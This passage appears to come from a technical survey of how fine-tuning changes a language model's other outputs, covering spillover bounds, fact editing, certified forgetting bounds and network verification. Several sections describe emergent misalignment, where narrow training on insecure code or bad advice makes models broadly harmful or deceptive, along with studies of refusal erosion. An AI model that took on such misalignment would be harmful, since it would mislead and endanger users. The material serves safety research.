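Suppose the evaluation inputs are (1, 0) and (1, −1), in equal numbers. Moving the weights a distance of 1 along the line adds about (0.71, 0.71) to them, which changes the two outputs by about 0.71 and 0. The average of the squared changes is 0.25, so γ is 0.5.

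Now let ‖r‖ be the total size of the errors that training has to remove, calculated like the length of an update. Let σ be the most that the outputs on the fine-tuning examples can change, in total, when the weights move a distance of 1. The theorem is that

spillover ≥ c × (γ‖r‖ / σ)²

where c is a fixed positive number. If γ is above zero, any lesson that changes the model's outputs must cause some spillover. Doubling the size of the change quadruples the minimum.

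When the model is linear, like the one with two weights, the proof is short:

1. To remove the errors, training must change the outputs on the fine-tuning examples by ‖r‖. A movement of length d changes them by at most σd, so the weights must move at least ‖r‖ / σ.
2. Every step of gradient descent is a combination of the examples' gradients, so the whole movement stays inside the tangent space.
3. By the definition of γ, a movement of length d inside that space causes an average squared change of at least γ²d² on the evaluation inputs.
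4. Spillover is half of that average, so it is at least ½(γ‖r‖ / σ)².

In the example, ‖r‖ is 1, σ is √2 and γ is 0.5, which gives a minimum of 0.0625. The actual changes are 0.5 and 0. Half the average of their squares is also 0.0625, so the bound is exact here.

In a non-linear model, the gradients change as the weights move, so later steps can leave the original tangent space and the linear estimate of each output is slightly off. Awasthi and colleagues show that neither error can cancel the spillover if the lesson requires a small enough movement. Earlier theorists proved that training works well by using the fact that the weights stay close to their starting point. Awasthi and colleagues use the same fact to show that the weights can move in only a few directions, so they can't avoid the ones that cause spillover.

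### How far the theorem applies

The theorem assumes that training minimises squared error, whereas language models normally train on log-probabilities. It also assumes that gradient descent fits the examples, that gradients change smoothly, that the weights move little, and that the fine-tuning examples have far fewer outputs in total than the model has weights. The last assumption excludes many fine-tuning runs. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000 outputs at every position, so 6,000 training answers of 200 tokens each would have 120 billion outputs, which is more than the number of weights in many models.

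Whether the weights move little enough depends on the training run. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2026) studies when a fine-tuned model behaves as if its outputs were linear in its weights. This approximation isn't always accurate, but it improves if training penalises movement away from the original weights. If the penalty is too strong, the model learns its task less well.

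The bound also weakens as the training set grows, because γ depends on the direction that disturbs the evaluation inputs least. Suppose the only evaluation input is (1, 0). With one training example, which raises the output at (1, 1) by 1, γ² is 0.5. A second example, which raises the output at (1, 2) by 1, expands the tangent space to the whole plane, including the direction (0, 1). Moving in that direction has no effect at (1, 0), so γ falls to zero and the theorem no longer guarantees any spillover. But the update that fits both examples is (1, 0), which changes the output at (1, 0) by 1, compared with 0.5 for the first example alone. A low γ is therefore no evidence that fine-tuning is safe, because safety would require an upper bound on spillover.

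Awasthi and colleagues tested the theory on linear models, two-layer networks and a small network with one attention layer, the component that lets language models combine information from different tokens. They trained each model on two populations of artificial inputs, A and B, then changed the labels of a few examples from A and fine-tuned on those. The inputs in each population lay close to a six-dimensional subspace, and the researchers varied how many of the six directions A and B shared. With 32 fine-tuning examples, the linear model's average spillover onto B rose from 0.0026 when A and B shared no directions to 0.1555 when they shared all six. In the attention model, it rose from 0.0062 to 0.1493.

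When all six directions are shared, B has the same distribution as A, so a change on B is the lesson applying to new examples of the same kind. The cases where only some directions are shared are more relevant to unintended effects, and spillover also rose with overlap in those cases.

In another experiment, A and B had the same average, but B was more spread out. Spillover grew as B's inputs moved farther from the fine-tuning data, so distance does not make an input safe. This growth is partly an effect of scale, as with (10, 10) in the two-weight model.

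These models are tiny, and Awasthi and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation still needs testing in the fine-tuning of real language models.

### Why keeping the weights close does not help

Developers often try to limit side effects by penalising movement away from the original weights. In the two-weight example, (0.5, 0.5) is already the shortest update that makes the intended change. A penalty can shrink it to, say, (0.4, 0.4), but then the output at (1, 1) rises by 0.8 instead of 1, and the output at (1, 0) rises by 0.4 instead of 0.5. The penalty reduces the intended change and the side effect in the same proportion.

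Awasthi and colleagues similarly found that the penalty greatly reduced how far the weights moved in their attention model, but that a large overlap still caused large spillover.

The direction of the update matters more than its size. AlphaEdit and the penalty in SEAT limit how much the model's responses to a sample of inputs change, rather than how much its weights change. Both can protect an answer even if the weights have to move farther, but only if the developer's sample represents it.

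Choosing a safe direction at the start may not be enough either. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines why harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals of dangerous requests. These refusals seem to depend on a small subspace of the weights. If updates were random, they would almost entirely miss it. With 3 billion weights and a subspace of 1,000 dimensions, only about one three-millionth of an update's squared length would fall inside it.

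Springer and colleagues proved that training can curve into such a subspace even if its first step avoids it. Suppose, for example, that a weight v affects safety, another weight u does not, both start at zero, and the fine-tuning loss is −u − uv. At the start, changing v alone doesn't change the loss, so the first step only increases u. But once u is above zero, increasing v also reduces the loss. After a short training time t, u is about t and v is about t²/2. If the damage to safety grows with the square of v, it grows with t⁴, so training for twice as long does about 16 times the damage.

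The proof requires the fine-tuning loss to curve in this way. Experiments confirmed that small models' safety behaviour is sensitive to relatively few directions, but measuring the curvature would have taken too much computation.

### Facts that change together

In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) calculated the cosine similarity between the gradients of pairs of facts from RippleEdits. Cosine similarity is 1 if two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, edits carried over better to related facts whose gradients were more similar to the edited fact's, with correlations as high as 0.85.

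But gradients can be similar even when the statements contradict each other. After an edit taught the models that Leonardo DiCaprio is a Syrian citizen, they completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the statement and its negation were very similar, so raising the probability of one also raised the other. The models also tended to answer "Syria" when asked what language he speaks, and the edit's gradient was closer to the gradient for that answer than to the gradient for "Arabic". In a bilingual model, however, the English and Chinese gradients for the same fact had almost nothing in common, and edits in one language mostly failed to carry over to the other.

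These results concern facts that ought to change; Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation for facts that ought to stay the same. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) studied side effects more broadly. They edited one fact in each of 1,000 pairs, drawn from a collection of 11,427 facts on many subjects, and measured how far the model's output for the other fact moved. Across five editing methods and three models with up to 8 billion weights, these shifts had a rank correlation of 0.31 to 0.69 with gradient similarity and 0.70 to 0.92 with the similarity of the model's internal activity at a single layer. The researchers chose pairs that covered a wide range of shifts, which probably makes both sets of correlations higher than they would be for random pairs.

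Internal activity may predict the shifts better because these editing methods add a matrix to the weights of certain layers. In the simplest case, the matrix adds b to the layer's output for one pattern of activity a. For another pattern a′, it adds b multiplied by (a · a′) / (a · a), so its effect depends on how similar the two patterns are. This is the same as the two-weight example, with internal activity in place of the inputs.

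*Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) reports that, in 10,000 edits to LLaMA and GPT-J, the ones that succeeded easily did more damage to other facts, while difficult edits tended to fail and do little damage. We should expect roughly this pattern if spillover grows with the size of the intended change, since a failed edit hardly changes anything.

Intervening on shared weights can test whether they cause the side effects, which a correlation can't show. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) identified the components that a model used for two different tasks, froze them, and fine-tuned the rest on one task. In every combination of model and tasks, performance on the other task was 2% to 84% better than after ordinary fine-tuning. This supports the shared-weights explanation, though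 freezing components also leaves less of the model free to change.

Similar evidence exists for emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* compared the gradients of insecure and secure code with those of a misaligned model's harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. In random pairs of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure example's gradient was more similar to those of the harmful answers 60% of the time in a Qwen model and 87% of the time in a Mistral model, where chance would give 50%. Both models had already been trained on insecure code, so that training may have created the similarity.

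### Removing a shared persona

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* looked for a shared structure in the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any harmful training. The study gave the model each answer twice, with instructions describing the speaker as dangerously reckless in one case and careful in the other. Because the answer's wording was identical, the difference in internal activity reflected the description of the speaker. For each of four subjects, the study kept the four main directions of this difference, which define a subspace within the model's 5,120 dimensions. The four subjects' subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

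The study then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while *projecting out* the subspace that the subjects shared, which means subtracting the part of the model's internal activity that lies in that subspace. For example, projecting the direction (1, 1) out of (3, 1) removes (2, 2) and leaves (1, −1). The table compares this with other interventions.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
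|---|---|---|
| Project the subspace out of internal activity during fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% without it; 27.5% with a random subspace |
| Project it out of the weight gradients during fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% without it |
| Project it out of internal activity after fine-tuning | About a third fewer | Almost no change with a random subspace |
| Add it to the original model's internal activity | Up to 45.4% | None with a random direction |

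The first and last results are good evidence that this subspace can cause broad misalignment, but they don't show that removing it blocks only the side effects. The model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, and its score on that task fell from 0.902 to zero. The study measured the task and the side effects with the same kind of alignment rating, so anything that improved the model's answers in general would have lowered the task score. Removing the subspace may have prevented the side effects by keeping the model from learning the task.

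Blocking weight updates along the subspace probably failed because a deep network has many ways to produce the same activity. Even if certain weights can't write to the subspace directly, changes elsewhere can alter what reaches it. However, the runs that blocked weight updates trained fewer kinds of weight matrix than the runs that altered internal activity, so the comparison between them isn't exact.

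The study considers two explanations for emergent misalignment. One is that the model infers what sort of author would write the training data. The other is that the optimiser changes directions that are useful for the narrow task, and some of these happen to affect other behaviour. The study favours the first, partly because the shared subspace existed before the fine-tuning. But the second explanation also relies on overlaps that existed before the fine-tuning, so this evidence doesn't favour either one.

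A better test compares the first training step on the same insecure code with and without the explanation that it was for a security course. Without the explanation, the step favoured misaligned answers more strongly on 69% of the test prompts, as the inference account predicts. But the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two versions shared, and ordinary harmless chat had a larger effect than insecure code. After full training, the models trained on the course version gave slightly more misaligned answers than those trained without the explanation (4.5–8.0%, compared with 1.8–5.2%). Inference may therefore explain part of the change, but much of it seems unrelated to the author's intentions.

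### Geometry and personas

Personas and overlapping gradients can be two ways of describing the same change in a model. Springer and colleagues use personas to describe what changes and geometry to explain why. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest that personas may be a higher-level description that tracks the changes without explaining how they happen.

A model with three weights shows how an explanation based on the assistant's character could be compatible with one based on gradients. Suppose the model predicts how reckless an answer will be from a weighted sum of three inputs. The first input is 1 for questions about code and 0 otherwise, the second is 1 for questions about money and 0 otherwise, and the third represents the assistant's character and is always 1. A code question is then (1, 0, 1) and a money question is (0, 1, 1). If training raises recklessness on code questions by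 1, the shortest update to the weights is (0.5, 0, 0.5), which also raises recklessness on money questions by 0.5. We can say that the assistant's character has become more reckless, or that the gradients for the two questions overlap in their third entry. Without the third input, the two questions would share no active inputs, so training on one wouldn't affect the other.

The real experiment differed from this three-weight model in two ways. In the three-weight model, training can still make the code answers reckless after the character input is removed, but the real model also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained on. Freezing the third weight would stop the spillover just as well as removing that input, but the block on the real model's weight updates made no difference.

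The explanations do conflict if "persona" means a single evil character that takes over the model everywhere. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* argues against the idea of such a character. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be less harmful the further the prompt was from the training data (average rank correlation −0.73). Telling the original model to be evil produced no such consistent pattern. Rewriting bad advice in the training data as code, or insecure code as advice, also reduced misalignment, by an average of 52.5%.

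That paper also disputes that all misaligned models share one internal direction. In one model trained on bad medical advice, removing the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code raised misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%. The persona subspace study, by contrast, found that three misaligned models had changed in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90. But those three were trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Both findings can be true, because different kinds of bad advice may change models in similar ways that differ from the changes caused by training on code.

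A narrower persona explanation is consistent with this evidence. Fine-tuning might strengthen persona-related features mainly on prompts that resemble the training data, as it did in the model that became misaligned when users mentioned fishing. Vetter and colleagues found that strengthening a single such feature could make as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and that adjusting these features could restore misaligned models almost to normal.

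Many side effects involve no change of persona. For example, no persona explains why a model would name Syria as DiCaprio's language. The clockwise stirring could also come from overlap between two meanings of "right" in the network, if an update to the political meaning also changes the spatial one.

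## What can be proved about a fine-tuned network

The lower bound on spillover proves that, when its conditions hold, ordinary fine-tuning must change some outputs it was not meant to change. A developer would rather have a proof that certain answers will stay the same, or that nothing outside a certain area will change. Several such guarantees exist, but each covers only a particular list of facts, an average score, or a region of inputs.

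### Bounding the chance of forgetting

Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tried to calculate in advance how likely a training run is to make a model forget a given fact. In each experiment they protected 64 facts, each with four possible answers, and then taught the model other facts using LoRA. A protected fact's *margin* shows how far the right answer is ahead:

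margin = log P(right answer) − log P(strongest wrong answer)

If the right answer has a probability of 45% and the most likely wrong answer has 20%, the margin is log(0.45/0.20), or about 0.81. The fact counts as forgotten if the margin is below zero at any of the checks, which take place every ten steps.

The training examples come in a random order, so two runs on the same data produce different weights. Su and Zhang therefore start with one *reference run* and record the margins along the way. Then they make *probes*. In each probe, they nudge the weights slightly at some point in the reference run, replay the rest of the run with the examples in the same order, and measure how far each margin moves. The reference run and the probes give four numbers for each fact:

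- **a** is the fact's lowest margin in the reference run, minus a safety allowance of 0.01.
- **V** is an estimate of how much the random order of examples will make the margin vary.
- **c** is the most that this randomness can move the margin in one training step.
- **R** allows for changes in the margin's sensitivity. The formula uses each nudge's effect at the end of the run, but the effect may be different partway through. R is the most that these differences can add up to.

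If R is smaller than a, the probability of forgetting the fact is at most

exp( −(a − R)² / (2 × (V + c(a − R)/3)) )

This comes from Freedman's inequality, which limits how far a sum of random steps can drift if no step is too large and the total variance is limited.

If a = 0.80, R = 0.30, V = 0.01 and c = 0.12, then a − R is 0.50, and the bound is exp(−0.25 / 0.06), or about 1.6%. Su and Zhang *certify* a fact if its bound is below 5%, so this one passes. A simplified version of the formula sets R to zero, which gives 0.05% for the same fact. If R were 0.80 or more, the complete formula would give no bound, but the simplified one would still give 0.05%.

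Su and Zhang tested both versions in 112 conditions, each a combination of model, data, learning rate and random seed. The models had 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. In nearly every condition, they repeated the training 32 times and counted how often the model forgot each fact.

| | Complete bound | Simplified bound |
|---|---|---|
| Facts certified, out of those that survived the reference run | 23.8% | 81.0% |
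| Conditions in which the bound failed | 0 | 14 |
| Certified facts forgotten, over all repeated runs | 0 of 34,256 | 344 of 118,928 |

The simplified bound failed on 34 facts, all of which had R ≥ a. Their margins typically varied between runs about 15 times as much as predicted from the probes. However, most facts with R ≥ a survived every run, so the complete bound leaves out many facts that were safe.

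The lack of failures in individual conditions is fairly weak evidence, because a 5% bound counted as failing only if the model forgot the fact in at least 8 of 32 runs. A fact with a true 10% risk of being forgotten would almost never reach that number. The pooled count is much stronger evidence, because the complete bounds would have allowed about 131 cases of forgetting and none occurred.

Even so, the proof covers only a linear approximation of the margin, not the model itself. Su and Zhang have not proved that the approximation stays close enough to the real margin, so the bound's success on real models is an experimental finding.

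### Why local measurements are not enough

The approximation is very accurate for small changes. At the lowest learning rate, its predicted effects on the margins correlated with the measured effects at 0.974 or higher. But five predictions about forgetting that Su and Zhang derived from the approximation failed on new data.

In the smallest model, forgetting a fact requires a weight change about 18 times as large as the largest one at which the approximation was checked. Random variation in an ordinary 40-step run moves the weights about ten times as far as that largest change.

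Su and Zhang prove that no amount of local measurement can determine how likely training is to make a model forget a fact. For any region around the starting weights, there are two smooth training processes that behave identically throughout the region, including their slopes, curvature and random noise, but have different probabilities of forgetting the fact by the second step. The difference can be any size up to 100 percentage points.

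One can construct such a pair from a process whose first step can carry the weights out of the region, by adding a smooth bump to its update rule that is zero inside the region and rises only outside it. Measurements inside the region cannot detect the bump. Once the weights leave, the bump can push the margin below zero in one process and keep it above zero in the other. If the two probabilities differ by 60 percentage points, any forecast based only on local measurements is wrong by at least 30 points for one of the processes.

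Real networks may not contain such bumps, but to rule them out, a developer needs a proof that the weights stay in the region or a limit on how sharply the network can change beyond it. Without either, the developer can only test complete runs, as Su and Zhang did.

The tests cover runs of 40 or 80 steps with plain gradient descent and a cap on the size of each gradient. With Adam, a more complex optimiser widely used for language models, the effects of the probes stopped growing in proportion to the nudges after about ten steps. The bounds also apply to only one starting point. With the same model and settings, different random seeds produced from 0 to 233 cases of forgetting.

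The probes typically take as much computation as 38 complete runs for 40 steps of training, and 68 for 80 steps. A developer could instead repeat the training 59 times. If the model never forgets a particular fact in those runs, the developer can be 95% confident that the risk of forgetting it is below 5%, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 4.8%. Repeating the training therefore takes less computation than the probes for the longer runs. Neither method is much use to someone who plans to train only once, since they can check the facts afterwards. Su and Zhang have in mind cases such as adapting a shared model for many users.

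A forgetting bound concerns lost knowledge, but the same calculation might apply to some unsupported beliefs. A tester could ask whether the Ondari River is real and include the answer "fictional" among those the bound covers. The bound would then limit the chance that training makes "real" the more likely answer. This would only work for questions the tester thought of in advance.

### Safe ranges for the weights

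*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate a range for every weight such that the model's average accuracy on an old task stays above a chosen level as long as every weight stays within its range. If later training pushes a weight outside its range, the developer moves it back to the nearest end. The guarantee then holds for any new data and any optimiser, so the developer doesn't have to predict the training run.

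In the model with two weights, suppose both weights are 0.5 and each may move by up to 0.1. The output at (1, 1) must lie between 0.8 and 1.2. If any output above 0.7 counts as correct, no update within these ranges can make the answer wrong. For a larger network, the method calculates the range of possible outputs one layer at a time. Checking a set of ranges this way takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally.

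The calculated ranges loosen with every layer because each layer's worst case builds on the one before. In a deep network, the permitted ranges for the early weights can shrink until those weights are nearly fixed. In the larger of the paper's two image experiments, only the final layer kept learning after the first task.

The guarantee also applies only to average accuracy, so if the chosen level is 95% over 1,000 facts, the model may get any 50 of them wrong.

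### Keeping the edit in a separate memory

A developer can also leave every original weight unchanged and store the new fact elsewhere. *Aging with GRACE* (2022) describes a memory attached to one layer of a frozen network. Each entry has a key (the internal activity that an edited prompt produced), a replacement for the layer's output, and a radius. If a new input produces activity within a key's radius, the network uses that key's replacement. Otherwise, the original network runs unchanged.

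The edited model therefore makes the same prediction as the original for any input outside every radius. This covers a vast number of untested prompts, and the only extra computation at run time is comparing each input with the stored keys. The bound on spillover doesn't apply because the edit leaves the shared weights unchanged.

However, the radius is measured in the network's internal activity, so a developer cannot easily tell which prompts lie within it. A large radius around a question about cakes might include questions about roast chicken, while a small one can exclude other wordings of the same question. *WISE* (2024) tracked GRACE through 15 successive edits and found that the radii shrank rapidly, because GRACE reduces them whenever two entries overlap. Paraphrases of the edited prompts then tended to fall outside the radii, and the model answered them as it would have without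 the edits.

### Changing only directions that protected facts do not use

AlphaEdit does change the weights, but in a way that should leave chosen facts alone. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, treat a weight matrix W as a memory that turns a key k, representing something like "the capital of France", into a value Wk that leads to the answer. They collect the keys of the facts to preserve in a matrix K₀ and restrict the edit Δ so that ΔK₀ = 0. It follows that

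(W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀

and the layer gives the same values as before for every protected key.

In the two-weight model, protecting the input (1, 0) means using the update (0, 1) instead of (0.5, 0.5). This update still raises the output at (1, 1) by 1 and leaves the output at (1, 0) unchanged, but it lowers the output at the unprotected input (1, −1) by 1.

Nobody can list everything a language model knows, so Fang and colleagues estimate K₀ from 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia. With that many keys, there is rarely a direction that none of them uses. The method therefore also allows changes in directions that the keys hardly use, so the equation holds only approximately in practice. Finding these directions takes one calculation per model, and later edits can reuse the result with almost no extra computation.

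The proof covers only the facts in the sample. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to an eight-billion-weight Llama 3 model and tested it on closely related facts that should have stayed the same. Its score fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. This was still the best result of the eight editing methods they compared, and ordinary fine-tuning scored 46.6%.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026, *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*) confirmed these scores and then kept editing. After 5,000 edits, the share of successful edits in the same Llama model had dropped from 99% to 49%, about what guessing between the old and new answers would give. Some models partly recovered by 10,000 edits, for reasons the researchers couldn't establish, but by then the Llama model's score on a broad knowledge test had fallen from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1.

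The method also worked badly on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that differences in design caused this. Gemma 2, for example, rescales a layer's output before passing it on, whereas AlphaEdit assumes that the network adds the output unchanged to its running total.

### Repairs with proofs

Researchers have developed repairs that provably fix specified errors in smaller networks. Many of these networks use units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. All the network inputs that switch on the same units form a *linear region*, where the network's output is a linear function of its input.

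In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Sotoudeh and Thakur keep the same units active for each input and change only the values that one layer calculates. The output is then linear in that layer's weights, so a computer can find a change that corrects the outputs for a finite list of inputs by solving a *linear program*, a standard kind of problem with efficient algorithms. The method can also correct the outputs for every input in a flat-sided region, because a linear function that meets linear conditions at the region's corners meets them throughout the region. The change may also affect outputs for inputs that the developer did not specify.

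Fu and Li limit those other changes in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021). Their method adds a small patch network that corrects one linear region and fades to zero outside it. Suppose a network has one input and gives wrong answers between 2 and 3. The patch could make the full correction there and fade out over a distance of 0.1 on each side, leaving the network's output unchanged for every input below 1.9 or above 3.1. Fu and Li prove that, if the patch fades quickly enough, it doesn't affect linear regions that don't touch the repaired one or introduce errors into neighbouring regions that were correct.

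This method comes closest of these to an edit that provably changes nothing else, but it is hard to apply to language models. Their layers usually include operations that are not linear even within small regions. Two wordings of a question can also produce very different internal activity, so a patch around one wording may have no effect on the other.

For networks that process language, the proofs cover specific listed examples. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repairs text classifiers by changing one layer near the output. A solver takes a list of sentences to correct and a list whose labels must stay the same, then searches for a small change that satisfies both. Because the solver relies on a linear approximation, the researchers check the result on the real network afterwards. The repaired network met the conditions for every sentence on both lists.

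Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, extend the method to models that generate text, in order to stop them from producing toxic continuations. They change the final weights, which turn the internal activity h into a score for each token. The gap between the scores of an acceptable token and a toxic one is

(w_acceptable − w_toxic) · h

This is exactly linear in the weights, so the solver can guarantee the gap without approximation. But the guarantee covers only one position in one piece of text. If the user changes an earlier word, h changes too and the guarantee no longer applies.

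### Proving that two networks agree

A more direct approach is to compare the old network f with the new one f′ and try to prove that

|f(x) − f′(x)| ≤ ε for every input x in some region

*SimCert* (2026) uses this definition to check that compressing a network has not changed it much. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a similar one to check that a small part of a network reproduces the whole network's answer. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) notes that a proof of this kind covers every input in the region, while an ordinary test covers only one.

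Calculating the range of each network's possible outputs separately can greatly overestimate how much the two networks differ. Suppose the original network multiplies its input by 1.00, the fine-tuned one multiplies it by 1.01, and the input lies between −1 and 1. The outputs lie between −1 and 1 for the original network and between −1.01 and 1.01 for the fine-tuned one. From these ranges alone, the outputs could differ by as much as 2.01. But both networks receive the same input, so their outputs differ by 0.01 times that input, which is at most 0.01.

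Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, therefore track the difference between the two networks from layer to layer. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) illustrates the advantage with two identical networks. The difference starts at zero and stays there, which proves that the networks agree, whereas errors build up when each network's range is computed separately. Fine-tuning often changes weights only slightly, so in principle it should suit this method.

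Two networks that agree within ε can still give different answers, because a tiny change can reverse two answers that are almost tied. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) shows that if no score changes by more than τ, an answer that leads by more than 2τ stays in front. Teuber and colleagues similarly require the new network to give the same answer only where the old one was confident. At 90% confidence, the top score leads every other by at least ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2, so the answer stays the same if no score moves by more than 1.

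No known algorithm can always decide quickly whether two networks give the same answers throughout a region of inputs. Teuber and colleagues proved that two networks' outputs agree within ε for 150 problems involving aircraft collision avoidance and 352 involving handwritten digits. They note that proving that the answers are identical over large parts of the input space is typically impossible, because the changed network behaves differently somewhere.

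The networks in these tests remain small. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) studied the related problem of comparing one network's outputs for two similar inputs. Its 817 problems came from collision avoidance, digits, small photographs and traffic signs. A standard collision-avoidance network has five inputs and about 300 hidden units, while the language models in Su and Zhang's study have billions of weights.

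*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) covers large models, but its method checks whether two programs carry out the same calculation in different ways, by matching the steps of one with equivalent steps of the other. This doesn't help with fine-tuning, because the new model is supposed to calculate something different.

### How these guarantees compare with conservativity

A conservative extension adds no new consequence anywhere in the old vocabulary. None of the guarantees for fine-tuned networks covers a vocabulary.

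| Method | What the proof covers | What could still change |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting bound | A linear approximation of each listed fact's margin | Facts that nobody listed |
| Safe weight ranges | Average accuracy on an old task | Individual answers |
| Separate memory | Every input outside the stored radii | Unrelated inputs inside a radius |
| AlphaEdit | One layer's output for the sampled facts | Facts outside the sample |
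| Sotoudeh and Thakur's repair | Listed inputs or regions | All other inputs |
| Fu and Li's patch | Regions that do not touch the repaired one | Inputs next to the repaired region |
| Agreement between networks | Every input in a chosen region | Inputs outside it |

Protecting a list of facts preserves much more in logic than in a network. If an enlarged theory keeps all the old axioms, it also keeps everything that follows from them. But a network's beliefs are not closed under deduction, so preserving "Birds have wings" and "A blackbird is a bird" does not guarantee that "Blackbirds have wings" is preserved, and the developer has to list it separately.

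Long lists of facts also weaken probabilistic guarantees. To be 95% sure that a model will keep all of 1,000 facts, the bounds on the chance of losing each fact must add up to no more than 5%, an average of 0.005% each.

A guarantee can cover a region of inputs without listing each one, but the region may not match a subject. The inputs that the network represents as close to a question about rivers may leave out some questions about rivers and include questions about other subjects.

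Some of these guarantees are stricter than conservativity in another respect. A conservative extension can still add any number of facts stated in new terms. A proof that the original and fine-tuned networks give the same output for every input would also show that the fine-tuned network had learned nothing new.

### Whether a contained edit can carry its consequences

A proof that an edit leaves all other answers unchanged also rules out changes that the new fact would justify. Suppose a developer teaches a model that cakes bake at 450 °F and proves that its answers about everything else are unchanged. The model's estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget stays the same, although the new fact supports a higher one. AlphaEdit's poor scores on the consequences of its edits show a milder form of this problem.

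The developer could enlarge the area to include the consequences, but would need to know them and their correct new answers in advance. Any consequence the developer overlooks keeps its old answer. Protecting too many facts can also do harm. If the protected facts include the old maintenance budget, the proof guarantees that the network will keep giving that outdated figure.

A separate memory might lead to some consequences of a stored fact without anyone listing them, because its guarantee applies to each prediction separately. A request for a bakery budget may lie outside every radius, so the model starts its answer exactly as before. If it then writes "Cakes bake at" while working out the costs, the text so far may fall within a radius, in which case the memory supplies 450 °F. The frozen network continues from there and can reach the same conclusions as if the user had stated the fact.

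Those conclusions would be the old model's inferences from the new fact, which is close to what "supported" means. But the model would draw them only if it happened to write out the relevant step. It might also abandon the claim when challenged, as Slocum and colleagues' models often did when a false fact was only in their prompt.

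## Comparing the model before and after

No one has yet proved what a fine-tuned language model will say in every case, so developers mostly have to test it. The basic method is to ask the original and fine-tuned models the same questions, then look for differences beyond what the fine-tuning was meant to teach.

### Adding a control

Suppose a developer uses synthetic documents to teach a model the false claim that cakes bake at 450 °F. Afterwards, the model calls the invented Ondari River real more often than before. The false claim might be responsible, but perhaps any long training run on synthetic documents would have the same effect. Comparing the model with the original can't show which explanation is right.

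A *matched control* can help test whether a particular feature of the data caused a change. It is a second fine-tuning run on data that differs from the first run's data only in that feature. The developer could take the same documents, change 450 °F back to 350 °F along with anything that depends on it, and train another copy of the original model with the same settings. If the control also starts calling the river real, the false temperature is probably not the cause.

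The tester then asks all three models four sets of questions:

- **The taught claim**, in many wordings and under challenge.
- **Its consequences**, such as how long a bakery's ovens will last.
- **Nearby facts** that should stay the same, such as the oven setting for roast chicken.
- **Unrelated matters**, such as rivers, politics and ethics.

To judge the consequences, it helps to list before training which changes the claim would support, since many changes look reasonable in hindsight. The tester should also ask each question several times and, if possible, repeat both training runs with different random seeds.

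For each set of questions, the *difference of differences* is

(taught model − original) − (control − original)

The percentages in this table are invented.

| Answer counted | Original | Control | Taught model | Change in control | Change in taught model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes bake at 450 °F | 1% | 1% | 96% | 0 | +95 | +95 |
| Bakery ovens wear out within ten years | 20% | 21% | 55% | +1 | +35 | +34 |
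| Roast chicken needs 450 °F | 4% | 5% | 16% | +1 | +12 | +11 |
| The Ondari River is real | 1% | 30% | 31% | +29 | +30 | +1 |

The first row is the lesson, and the second is a consequence that the lesson supports, at least in direction. The lesson does not support the change for roast chicken, and the false temperature caused most of it. The false temperature had almost no effect on the answers about the river, but the taught model's answers there still changed by 30 points without support from the lesson.

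Both runs started from the same model, so the original's score cancels out and the last column is the taught model's score minus the control's. A tester who looked only at that column would miss the river result. The control helps to find the cause of a change, but measuring how much the model has changed requires the original's score.

### Eight kinds of misbehaviour

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* applies this design to emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training. Most earlier studies asked from a handful to about fifty questions and reported a single rate of bad answers. That rate can be high even if misbehaviour hasn't spread beyond what the model was trained on, because the original model may already have misbehaved, the questions may overlap with the training data, or the training may have made the model less competent.

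The study's benchmark, EMERGE, is designed to separate these possibilities. It has 3,202 test items, about 400 for each of eight behaviours. The researchers fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 harmful datasets, including insecure code, incorrect legal advice and wrong mathematics, which produced 104 fine-tuned models. They also trained a control for each one, using the same prompts with good answers for 12 of the datasets. Two other language models judged the results.

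To account for existing misbehaviour, EMERGE compares each model with its original version. If r is the rate of a behaviour before training and r′ the rate afterwards, the shift is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

The shift is the share of the possible increase that happened. For example, about 70% of Gemma-4-31B's answers to the deception questions counted as deceptive before fine-tuning, so the rate could rise by at most about 30 percentage points. Fine-tuning raised it by 12 points on average, a shift of roughly 0.4.

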